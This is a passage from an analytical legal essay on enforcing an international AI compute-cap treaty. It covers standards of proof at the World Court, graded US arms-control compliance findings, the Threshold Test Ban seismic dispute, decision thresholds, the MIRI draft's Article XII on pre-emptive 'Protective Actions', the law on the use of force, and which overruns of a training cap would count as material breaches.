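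The lawfulness of a countermeasure can therefore depend on facts that the state learns only afterwards. If A is 95% sure that B's undeclared building holds AI chips, closes its own sites to B's inspectors, and then learns that the building holds ordinary servers, A has broken the treaty. B may then demand reparation and take its own countermeasures. If A acts on a hunch that turns out to be right, it has at least met the requirement of a prior breach. A state that suspends a treaty under Article 60 runs the same risk of being wrong about the breach.

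### What the World Court accepts as proof

If the dispute reaches a court, the state that asserts a fact normally has to prove it. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, Bosnia argued that because it was alleging a breach of treaty, it only had to show that its account was more likely than not to be true. Serbia argued for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice (2007) held that charges of exceptional gravity require "fully conclusive" evidence, both that the acts happened and that they are attributable to the state. For the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

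The Court found that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica but did not attribute it to Serbia. It did find that Serbia had failed in its duties to prevent and punish genocide. Similarly, a party to a compute cap might prove that an illegal training run had happened but not that the government had ordered it. The party might then have to rely on the MIRI draft's separate duty to prevent such runs.

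Serbia had also blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council's records, and Bosnia argued that this should shift the burden of proof on some points. The Court did not order Serbia to produce the full text, and observed that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, mainly from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. A state accusing a secretive rival of illegal AI training would rarely have comparable evidence.

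Most accusations are less grave than genocide, and the standard of proof for them is harder to state. Bills, in a thesis at Lund University, found that the Court uses a flexible requirement of "sufficient" evidence outside the gravest cases. The Oil Platforms case shows how unclear this standard can be. American forces destroyed Iranian oil platforms in October 1987 and April 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war. The United States claimed self-defence both times, first because a missile had hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and then because a mine had damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*.

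In 2003 the International Court of Justice found the evidence against Iran insufficient in both incidents. On the missile, the United States offered satellite pictures of alleged launch sites, but the judges did not find them clear enough. The United States had no fragments of the missile. A Kuwaiti officer testified that he had seen it pass overhead, but he did so ten years later, and the Arabic text of his statement left out the direction of flight. The United States also cited shipping publications that blamed Iran, and the Court answered that many reports of a fact may come from one source.

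The evidence on the mine was stronger. Moored mines found in the same area had serial numbers matching those of mines aboard an Iranian vessel that American forces had boarded. But both sides in the war were laying mines, and the Court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have laid the mine, because the United States had the burden of proof.

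Judge Rosalyn Higgins, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, faulted the Court for not identifying the standard of proof. The criticism is fair, since the judgment doesn't specify how much more evidence the United States needed. The Court might accept weaker evidence from a state defending a trade restriction than from one defending an armed attack. Still, satellite pictures and second-hand reports are the kind of evidence A would have in the first weeks after it noticed B's building.

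The Corfu Channel case offers some help to a state in that position. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a naval officer named Kovacic, said he had seen mines loaded onto the ships at the port of Šibenik. The International Court of Justice (1949) sent two naval experts there to check, but still found the evidence not certain enough for so grave a charge.

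Britain's fallback argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court held that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof. But a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and cannot simply plead ignorance. Because the victim cannot collect evidence there, it should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and lookouts on the shore would have seen ships laying mines. By 11 votes to 5, the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known of the minefield and had given no warning.

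A could build a similar case from chip shipments, electricity use and the movements of engineers, and B could not answer it just by saying it knew nothing about the building. But the Court was more flexible about the kind of evidence than about the degree of certainty, and accepted inferences only if they left "no room for reasonable doubt".

### Graded findings in American reports

Governments usually have to decide long before any court could rule, and without a court's standard of proof. The Congressional Research Service describes the step from intelligence analysis to a finding on compliance as essentially political, because some uncertainty always remains and leaders must judge how much of it matters. It adds that new data can make the picture less clear if they conflict with the old.

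The Reagan administration dealt with this uncertainty by grading its accusations. Its reports to Congress, which began in January 1984, called some Soviet conduct a "violation", some a "probable" or "likely" violation, and some an "ambiguous situation". The administration put the ability to reload missile-defence launchers quickly, which the ABM Treaty restricted, in the last group. Grades could change as evidence arrived. In 1984 it wrote that the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty, and a year later it dropped the qualification.

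The grades let officials report a suspicion without overstating it, but they did not correspond to published percentages, and the difference between "probable" and "likely" was never clear. Officials also graded each charge separately. In 1991 the United States found that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith over the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe, but that it had only "probably" violated the INF Treaty's rules on eliminating them.

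A grade has no legal effect of its own. A finding of "probable violation" is enough for a protest or for retorsion, but a state that takes countermeasures on that finding risks acting unlawfully if no violation occurred.

### The Threshold Test Ban dispute

The United States later withdrew one such finding. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. It did not enter into force until 1990, but from 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect the limit. The United States could not measure Soviet explosions on site, so it estimated their size from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away.

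Seismologists convert the magnitude of a signal into an explosive yield with a formula. For the main American and Soviet test sites it looks roughly like this, with rounded figures:

**magnitude = 4.10 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons) + bias**

The bias corrects for geology. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, while the older, colder rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits them well. An explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore produces a stronger distant signal than one of the same size in Nevada. American scientists had calibrated their formula in Nevada, where they knew the yields, so they had to estimate the bias for Semipalatinsk.

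Small changes in the bias make a large difference because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose stations record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.08.

| Assumed bias | Estimated yield | Apparent compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 440 kilotons | Nearly three times the limit |
| 0.2 | about 240 kilotons | Well over the limit |
| 0.35 | about 150 kilotons | At the limit |

Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that by 1987 an interagency committee was split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably violated the treaty. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that they had, while the State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not. The agencies disagreed mainly about the bias. The geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had argued for a higher value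 than the government used.

President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation, the phrase his administration had used since 1984. The next year the two countries agreed that each would measure one test at the other's site. At Semipalatinsk, American scientists used a method called CORRTEX, lowering a cable into the ground close to the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. They compared that yield with the seismic signal from the same explosion to check the bias directly. The higher value was right, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge.

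Hafemeister thinks the 1987 decision was politicised, because an accusation of cheating relieved the pressure on Washington to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. His own department was on the side that turned out to be right, and a president facing a three-to-three split could have accepted the Pentagon's estimate in good faith. But Hafemeister has a strong point about the science, because Evernden and Sykes had reached the correct answer without access to the Soviet site.

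Recording more tests would not have corrected the mistake. If the assumed bias was too low, every large Soviet test looked too big, and a long series of apparent violations came from a single error. The World Court saw the same problem in news reports that share a source.

The error did limited damage because the American response was mild. The United States kept to the 150-kiloton limit and insisted on better verification, which it obtained in a new protocol in 1990. If it had responded to the "likely" violation by testing above the limit, it might have been the first state to exceed it.

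### A rule for acting on probabilities

Decision theory offers a simple way to set the level of certainty. Let *p* be the probability that B is cheating, *F* the cost of responding to B if it is innocent, and *H* the harm of not responding if it is guilty. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. A should respond when the second is larger, which is when:

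**p > F / (F + H)**

If, as the jurist William Blackstone wrote, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer, then *F* is ten times *H* and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. For treaties, *F* and *H* both depend on the response. The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

| Response by A | F | H | Respond if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a short-notice inspection | 5 | 45 | 10% |
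| End the cap and resume large training runs | 240 | 80 | 75% |

An unnecessary inspection causes some friction and expense, but ending the cap over a building that complies with it destroys a working treaty. Even if B is violating the cap, ending it only lets A keep pace with B. If the probability of a violation is 40%, A should therefore demand the inspection and leave the treaty in place.

Suppose B refuses inspection. If a guilty state would refuse 80% of the time and an innocent one, worried about trade secrets, 20% of the time, the probability that B is cheating rises from 40% to about 73%, just short of the second threshold. If innocent states refused half the time, it would rise only to about 52%, so A needs to know how often innocent states refuse.

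The rule assumes that A has a reliable estimate of *p*, which the test ban dispute gives reason to doubt. It also conflicts with the law. Under the rule, A should end the cap at 80% certainty, yet in one case out of five it would have no legal ground for doing so. A can allow for this by counting its liability as part of *F*. If that adds 80 units, the threshold for ending the cap rises from 75% to 80%, but the response would still be unlawful if B were innocent.

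A more serious accusation lowers the certainty a government needs before it acts, but raises the certainty the World Court requires. If B's secret training run could do ten times as much harm, *H* rises from 80 to 800 and the government's threshold falls to about 23%. The two standards differ partly because courts usually assign responsibility for past events, while governments are trying to prevent future ones. A wrong finding of grave misconduct is also harmful in itself. Even so, a government that saw a one-in-four chance that another state was secretly conducting a potentially catastrophic training run would have a strong reason to act but very little legal support.

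Finally, a government applying the rule may count only the harm to itself and ignore the harm it does to an innocent state. Accusing a rival can even benefit the government politically, whether or not the rival is guilty. If Hafemeister is right about 1987, *F* was close to zero or negative for the Reagan administration, so almost any evidence would justify an accusation under the rule.

### Ambiguous findings about AI

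Researchers who study AI verification expect inconclusive evidence to be common. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions whistleblowers and intelligence agencies that find only suggestive evidence, and technical tests that find anomalies with innocent explanations. It lists responses from least to most severe, much as the decision rule would.

The inspecting side would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts. It could then investigate the suspicious site or organisation more intensively, with more random samples, interviews or satellite coverage. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly makes nuclear plants take a new inventory of their material, and the expense gives operators a reason to keep good records. More intrusive checks would come next, up to reading a developer's code, which would expose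 commercial secrets.

In extreme cases the inspectors could demand that the suspect shut down some or all of its declared computing clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the high economic cost. The shutdown also would not stop a secret run in B's undeclared building.

Their last option is to apply part of a penalty, or to apply it with some probability, so that a state cannot escape punishment for a large violation by splitting it into many doubtful ones. This makes sense as deterrence but fits poorly with the law on countermeasures, under which partial proof does not justify a partial countermeasure. The penalty would have to be retorsion, or the treaty would have to authorise it. A treaty could also make refusal to cooperate a separate violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. State A would then have to prove only that state B had turned the inspectors away.

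Better evidence would reduce the number of doubtful cases. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between them, and interviews with staff. Because the layers are largely independent, one wrong assumption, like the seismic bias, would not corrupt every source. Many of the technical layers do not exist yet and need substantial research.

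The value of a clean report also depends on how well the verification system detects violations. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures by the strongest nuclear verification systems, though they had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier system that concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. If inspectors under a compute cap visited only declared clusters and found nothing wrong, A would have almost no reason to lower its estimate of the probability that B was training a model at an undeclared one.

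## When a violation can justify force

Suppose an engineer defects with training logs that end A's doubts about B's building. The logs show that B is training a model far above the cap. B has violated the treaty's central provision, so A may suspend the treaty under Article 60 or take countermeasures. But the breach does not entitle A to bomb the building.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another, with no exception for broken treaties. Neither Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties nor the law of countermeasures allows force. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state's unlawful arming of another country's rebels did not entitle a third state to respond with force. A training run that exceeds the cap involves no force, so it is an even weaker justification for force.

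The Charter has two exceptions to its ban on force. The Security Council may authorise force under Chapter VII if it finds a threat to the peace. That takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so B could block authorisation if it were the United States or China. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Britain also recognises a disputed third ground, averting an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe, which it relied on over Kosovo.

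### The dispute over imminent attacks

Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and think a state must wait until an attack has begun. Others point out that it calls self-defence an "inherent" right, and conclude that it kept an older rule allowing a state to forestall an imminent attack. The classic statement of that rule came after British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. In 1841, Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

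Peter Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, took the second view on 7 March 2003, in advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair that the Guardian later published as *Full text* (2005). He wrote that force had to be proportionate and the only means of averting an actual or imminent attack. What counted as imminent could depend on the circumstances, such as whether the threat came from terrorists or nuclear weapons. But he rejected the broader American doctrine of pre-empting future dangers, which in his opinion international law did not recognise.

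The Security Council had faced a similar claim in 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq would have used the reactor to make bombs. The Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Osirak is probably the closest precedent for a strike on a data centre, because Israel attacked a building for what its owner might later produce there.

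### Iraq and the revival argument

In 2003, the United States and Britain made the best-known attempt to base a war on a "material breach". Iraq's duties to disarm came from the Security Council, so the two governments did not rely on Article 60.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council authorised states in Resolution 678 to use "all necessary means" to reverse the invasion and restore peace in the area. Its *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the ceasefire terms in April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. The formal ceasefire took effect once Iraq officially accepted these terms.

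British and American lawyers argued that Resolution 687 had only suspended the Security Council's earlier authorization to use force against Iraq, and that a violation serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire would revive that authorization. On this argument, the right to use force came from the Council rather than from the breach itself.

The Council criticised Iraq repeatedly, but its wording varied. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's Iraq Inquiry report, quotes the Council's finding of August 1991.

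| Date | The Council's response to Iraq | Force that followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 1991, Resolution 707 | Found a "material breach" of the ceasefire terms | None directly |
| January 1993, two statements by the Council's president | Condemned particular failures to comply | Strikes between 13 and 18 January |
| November 1998, Resolution 1205 | Condemned a "flagrant violation" | Operation Desert Fox, American and British bombing in December |
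| November 2002, Resolution 1441 | Found a continuing "material breach" and gave Iraq a final opportunity | Invasion in March 2003 |

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, which is awkward for anyone who treats "material breach" as a legal trigger for force. Resolution 1205 did not use the phrase, and the Jamestown Foundation's *UN Security Council Issues Resolution Condemning Iraq* reported at the time that the text did not mention force. The Council had threatened Iraq with the "severest consequences" that March, in a resolution reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, but it had not said who would impose them.

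The two allies also disagreed about who could decide whether Iraq was in breach. Goldsmith explained that the United States considered this a matter of objective fact, which each state could assess for itself. He knew of no other state that agreed. Britain held that the Council had set the ceasefire conditions, so only the Council could decide whether Iraq had broken them badly enough. The American view resembles ordinary treaty law, under which each party judges a breach at its own risk. But a mistaken invasion is much harder to undo than a mistaken suspension of a treaty, which a state can end by resuming performance.

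### Resolution 1441

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, adopted unanimously on 8 November, did not settle the disagreement. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. False statements in Iraq's weapons declaration and failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach, which inspectors would report to the Council "for assessment". The Council would then meet to "consider the situation". The Council also reminded Iraq that it had warned of "serious consequences".

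The resolution's negotiators deliberately left open how serious a failure had to be, who would decide that it was a material breach, and whether there would be a second resolution explicitly authorising force, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*. France and Russia had proposed requiring the Council to "decide" what happened next, but the United States refused. When the Council voted, Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, agreed that the text had no "automaticity" and said that a further breach would return to the Council (UN News (2002)). The American ambassador insisted that the resolution did not stop a state from acting to enforce earlier ones. Mexico and Ireland said force would require a further Council decision.

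Goldsmith's opinion changed as the war approached. In November he told Downing Street that he was "not at all optimistic" about the legal position without a second resolution. The Iraq Inquiry records that in his draft advice of 14 January 2003 he still said that a further Council decision was needed. After hearing from British negotiators and visiting Washington, he advised on 7 March that a second resolution was the safest course, but that there was "a reasonable case" without one. He warned that a court might well disagree. On 13 March, after the armed forces and the civil service had asked for a clear answer, he concluded that the "better view" was that war would be lawful.

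Goldsmith's argument depended on the Council having decided in advance that any failure to cooperate would be a material breach, but someone still had to establish that Iraq had failed to cooperate. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, Goldsmith's office asked Blair on 14 March to confirm that he believed Iraq had committed further material breaches, and Blair's private secretary confirmed it the next day. The Prime Minister therefore assessed the breach himself, although Britain had always maintained that the Council should do so.

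The reply that only the Council could decide seems stronger. In Resolution 687 the Council reserved to itself any further steps needed to implement the ceasefire. Goldsmith himself noted that, on the American reading of Resolution 1441, force could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed it after the required discussion. That reading makes the discussion a formality. The rejection of the word "decide" is the best evidence on the other side, and Goldsmith took it seriously. But he admitted that, apart from American assurances and a couple of telegrams about French negotiators, he had little proof that France and others had knowingly accepted the American reading.

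The Iraq Inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal. Its chairman, John Chilcot, called the way the government had settled the legal basis "far from satisfactory", as Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry* reported. A Dutch inquiry concluded in 2010 that the invasion lacked an adequate mandate under international law. American-led search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

Even if the British argument was right, it would not help A. It relied on the Council having authorised force against Iraq in 1990. The Council has never authorised force over AI training, so B's breach would have no authorisation to revive.

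### Article XII of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft treaty tries to supply the missing authority. In Article XII, the parties recognise that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten all of them, and that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". The article then authorises Protective Actions. Its two published versions are nearly identical.

A party may act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of Article I or Articles IV to VIII. Article I is the general ban, and Articles IV to VIII cover training, the location of chips, chip production, monitoring of chip use, and research. The party doesn't need the Executive Council's permission, though the Council may also recommend action.

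It could be hard to prove that an activity is "aimed at" superintelligence, because a developer can always claim a more modest goal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* removes most of this difficulty for training runs by requiring the parties to assume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation. Scher and colleagues word this presumption the same way, except for the name of the authorising body. Neither version gives the accused a way to rebut it, so a company that secretly trained an oversized weather model would be treated as if it were building superintelligence.

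The presumption doesn't cover undeclared chips. If A can prove only that B's building holds a covered chip cluster, A has shown a violation of Article V but still needs credible evidence of what B intends to do with the cluster.

Refusing a challenge inspection is not a listed trigger either, because those inspections come under Article X. A refusal arguably violates Article I, which is listed, because that article obliges each party to carry out every verification arrangement in the treaty. But turning away inspectors is not in itself an activity aimed at superintelligence, so A would still need evidence of one, and the refusal could add to that evidence. Blocking the continuous monitoring of a declared cluster is closer to a trigger, since it violates Article VII, but it raises the same question of aim. The treaty's test is stricter than that of Resolution 1441, under which Iraq's failure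 to cooperate with inspectors was itself a material breach.

If the trigger is met, the article restricts what a party may do and for how long:

- **Last resort.** Trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".
- **Measures.** Parties may sabotage AI development through cyber operations, seize chip clusters, and use military force to disable or destroy AI hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate.
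- **Purpose.** A party may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims.
- **Public statement.** At the start, or as soon as security permits, the acting party must explain its purpose, identify the activities and assets it is targeting, and state the conditions on which it will stop.
- **Ending.** The action must end when the treaty body certifies that the activity has stopped, when the chips or other assets have verifiably been surrendered or destroyed, or when the acting party decides that the threat has abated.
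- **No retaliation.** Other parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or as aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions.

The exception to last resort for time-sensitive cases could cover almost any covert training run, leaving the rule with little effect. A thousand H100s at full speed would pass the draft's training limit in about twelve days, and sanctions rarely work that quickly. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for resolving disputes, including five days for the accused party to provide clarification, in the hope that parties will wait for a ruling. They accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it.

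The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary or disproportionate, it can respond as it would to a treaty violation. This review does little to protect B during a missile strike. B's promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and B will have to judge for itself, within hours, whether the strike meets them.

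### Consent to strikes

A government can consent to foreign force on its territory, as it does when it invites allied troops to help against rebels. It is much less clear whether a government can consent years in advance to an attack it will oppose when it comes. Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' Charter obligations override their obligations under other treaties. The Vienna Convention also makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, and the International Law Commission gave the Charter's ban on force as a leading example of one. Article XII can therefore work only if B's advance consent means the strike does not violate the ban.

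Article XII of the MIRI draft has precedents. In 2000, African states gave the African Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. But the Union's Assembly has to approve the intervention, whereas any single party can act under Article XII. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is closer to the MIRI draft and more worrying. Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to act alone, with the "sole aim" of restoring the arrangements that the treaty protected. Turkey invoked that right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still in northern Cyprus. Whether the treaty's word "action" included military action was disputed from the 1960s. Article XII explicitly allows military measures, but its ban on occupation would depend on the occupier's good faith, much as the limit in the Cyprus treaty did.

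Consent is probably a good defence if B's government still agrees when the strike comes, for instance because a rogue company is doing the training and B cannot stop it. If B's government objects, the defence is weak, and B would probably argue that it had withdrawn its consent. To guard against this argument, the draft requires a party to give twelve months' notice to leave and keeps Protective Actions available against it afterwards.

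### States outside the treaty

Article XII also covers states that never joined. Under the Vienna Convention's general rule, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so a non-party is not bound by the compute cap, the presumption about its aims or the promise not to retaliate. If A bombed a data centre in such a state, the treaty would give A no legal defence against that state, which could invoke its right of self-defence and ask its allies for help.

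Withdrawal normally releases a state from further obligations under a treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise, as the MIRI draft does. State A could therefore argue that a former party's consent still applies after withdrawal, although the doubts about advance consent would remain.

The Security Council can bind states that have not joined a treaty. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could impose a compute cap in the same way and authorise force against violators, if no permanent member vetoed the resolution.

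### Self-defence against a training run

Without valid consent or Council authorisation, A would have to show that it was acting in self-defence. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. B fires nothing across a border and may not want to harm anyone, and if the drafters are right about superintelligence, B will be harmed too.

A's best argument is that if nobody could control a superintelligence after its training, the last opportunity to stop it might come before the run ended. Goldsmith accepted that imminence depends on the kind of threat, and some lawyers would allow a state to act in its last window of opportunity to prevent an attack. The argument would be serious if A had strong evidence that a particular run would produce an uncontrollable superintelligence.

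The draft's trigger requires much less than that, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the training limit low. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that limit, and its release was not an armed attack. The parties may presume that a similar run is aimed at superintelligence, but the presumption cannot make the run an imminent attack under the Charter. A strike on that basis would look much more like the strike on Osirak.

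Necessity, another defence in international law, seems to fit the danger better. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. But necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, so it cannot justify aggression. It might excuse a cyber operation that corrupted B's training run without damaging equipment. The law of countermeasures might also excuse such an operation if B were a party to the treaty. An operation that destroyed the chips would probably count as force. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, a use of force.

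Even when the use of force is lawful, an attacker may strike only objects that contribute effectively to military action, and a company's data centre may not qualify. Under Article XII, parties are to limit civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That is looser than the law of armed conflict, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, however important the mission.

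### The case for writing it down

Scher and colleagues recognise that a treaty could leave all this unstated, as similar agreements often do. They include Article XII because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement and works better when everyone knows the consequences. Written rules also let them define when a Protective Action is acceptable and restrict its misuse. They cite as precedents Operation Desert Fox and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states use force in this way, but do not establish that it is lawful.

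The argument about restrictions is good. A state that feared superintelligence enough might bomb a data centre whether or not a treaty mentioned such strikes, and a duty to publish its aims and stopping conditions would let other governments hold it to them. A ban on regime change would also have been a serious obstacle to the invasion of Iraq.

But Article XII also gives an attacker a legal argument that it would not otherwise have. The draft does not define "credible evidence", and the World Court requires far stronger proof for grave accusations. A state that wanted to destroy a rival's AI industry could present its evidence as credible, describe the situation as time-sensitive and face review only after the chips were destroyed. Requiring an independent finding before any use of force would reduce that danger but slow the response. The United States and China could also sponsor a Security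 Council resolution alongside the treaty, authorising force under specified conditions. That would give Protective Actions a much firmer legal basis, provided the resolution stated who decides that a violation has occurred.

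## Which violations of a compute cap would be material

Even if A cannot lawfully bomb B's data centre, it may be able to suspend or end the treaty, provided B's violation is material. Neither the MIRI draft nor the main earlier text for a compute cap defines a material breach, so the definition in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would apply. Most cases would depend on whether B violated an essential provision. Governments would certainly rewrite these texts before signing them. International proposals for controlling compute are still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

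### The limits in the two drafts

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³. Post-training is further training of a model after its main training, and here it also covers any training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many are free to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using those models, so the lower limit restricts how much anyone can improve them. A government must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ before it starts, and inspectors must approve it and may monitor it. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same figures.

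The draft also requires each party to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few hobbyists. Each party must register its clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

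The two versions of the draft define a cluster slightly differently. *Article II* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website counts only computing speed, while Scher and colleagues also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 chip is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s in one building would be a covered chip cluster under Scher and colleagues' version but not under the website's version.

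Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a shorter treaty while at the AI company Conjecture.

| Subject | MIRI draft | Miotti's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training runs above 10²³ | AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Intermediate range | 10²² to 10²⁴: report to the treaty body, approval, monitoring | 10²¹ to 10²⁴: regulation by each state |
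| Chips | Declare clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, with no number |
| Inspection | Continuous checks at declared sites; challenge inspections elsewhere | A promise to negotiate a protocol |
| Unit of computation | 16-bit equivalent or actual operations, whichever is higher | 32-bit operations |

Under Miotti's ban, each state must prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above the limit, with no exception for existing ones. A state that let its citizens keep a downloaded model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be violating the central provision on the day the treaty took effect.

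Other proposals would set different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Bilge that would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for an international laboratory and set a further limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A private run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could be lawful under the MIRI draft, if approved, but not under Bilge's plan.

### Which provisions are essential

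The cap itself is essential on any sensible view. B might argue that a run that could not have produced superintelligence violated nothing essential, because the purpose of the MIRI draft is to prevent superintelligence. But Article I also bars activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. The cap would have little use if B could excuse each run by arguing afterwards that it had been harmless.

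The duty to declare chips is essential because, if states could keep large clusters secret, the others would have no good way of knowing whether anyone was observing the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that one way to enforce an agreement is to set a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, then verify all the compute above it. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, partly because a cluster that small would take about two years to reach the training cap.

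Access for inspectors is essential for the same reason. The preamble says the agreement's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". As with older arms control treaties, a government that distrusted its rivals would probably not have signed without inspections.

The duty to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ is harder to classify. Reporting lets inspectors check the code before training and refuse unapproved techniques. However, Scher and colleagues consider models at the bottom of this range harmless so far, and chip monitoring should reveal a large run even without a report. The web treaty is more relaxed. Under its *Article IV*, a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, and the agency does not tell other states about a declared run unless it finds a violation. I would not call the reporting duty clearly essential, but a court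 could reasonably disagree.

Restrictions on research are probably essential, since the cap would become less effective every year without them. Miotti's treaty also obliges the parties to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI, and a poorer country with no large AI industry might join mainly for that reason. If richer parties refused to discuss sharing, that country could argue that they had violated an essential provision, even if they had kept every training run under the cap.

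### One per cent over the cap

Suppose B's government trains a model with 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the strict reading of Article 60, any violation of an essential provision is material, so A may end the treaty. A may not end it if Article 60 also requires the violation itself to be significant.

A 1% overrun is trivial in technical terms. If better algorithms triple efficiency each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could get the same benefit by waiting a little over three days. By the same calculation, a run at ten times the cap is equivalent to about two years of algorithmic progress.

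A would also struggle to prove the overrun. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip computation meters and cryptographic proof of compliant training among the technologies not yet good enough for treaty use. Without them, A would have to estimate the total from electricity use, chip numbers and the developer's own records, and such an estimate could not distinguish 1.01 from 0.99.

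The argument for treating every overrun as material is that a numerical limit is supposed to prevent arguments about degree. If 1% over is excusable, developers will aim for 1% over, and then somebody will argue that 3% is excusable too. But even if an overrun is not material, A could still respond with a protest or proportionate countermeasures. If B kept exceeding the cap deliberately, A could argue that the breach had become material by citing the World Court's emphasis on "deliberate and persistent" violation in the Namibia case.

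The strict reading would also weaken the accusation of material breach. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a cap like MIRI's and considers a world in which the parties cannot switch off each other's chips. States would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. If a rounding error and a secret programme are both called material breaches, the accusation will do little damage to any state's reputation. The significance requirement therefore seems the better rule for the cap.

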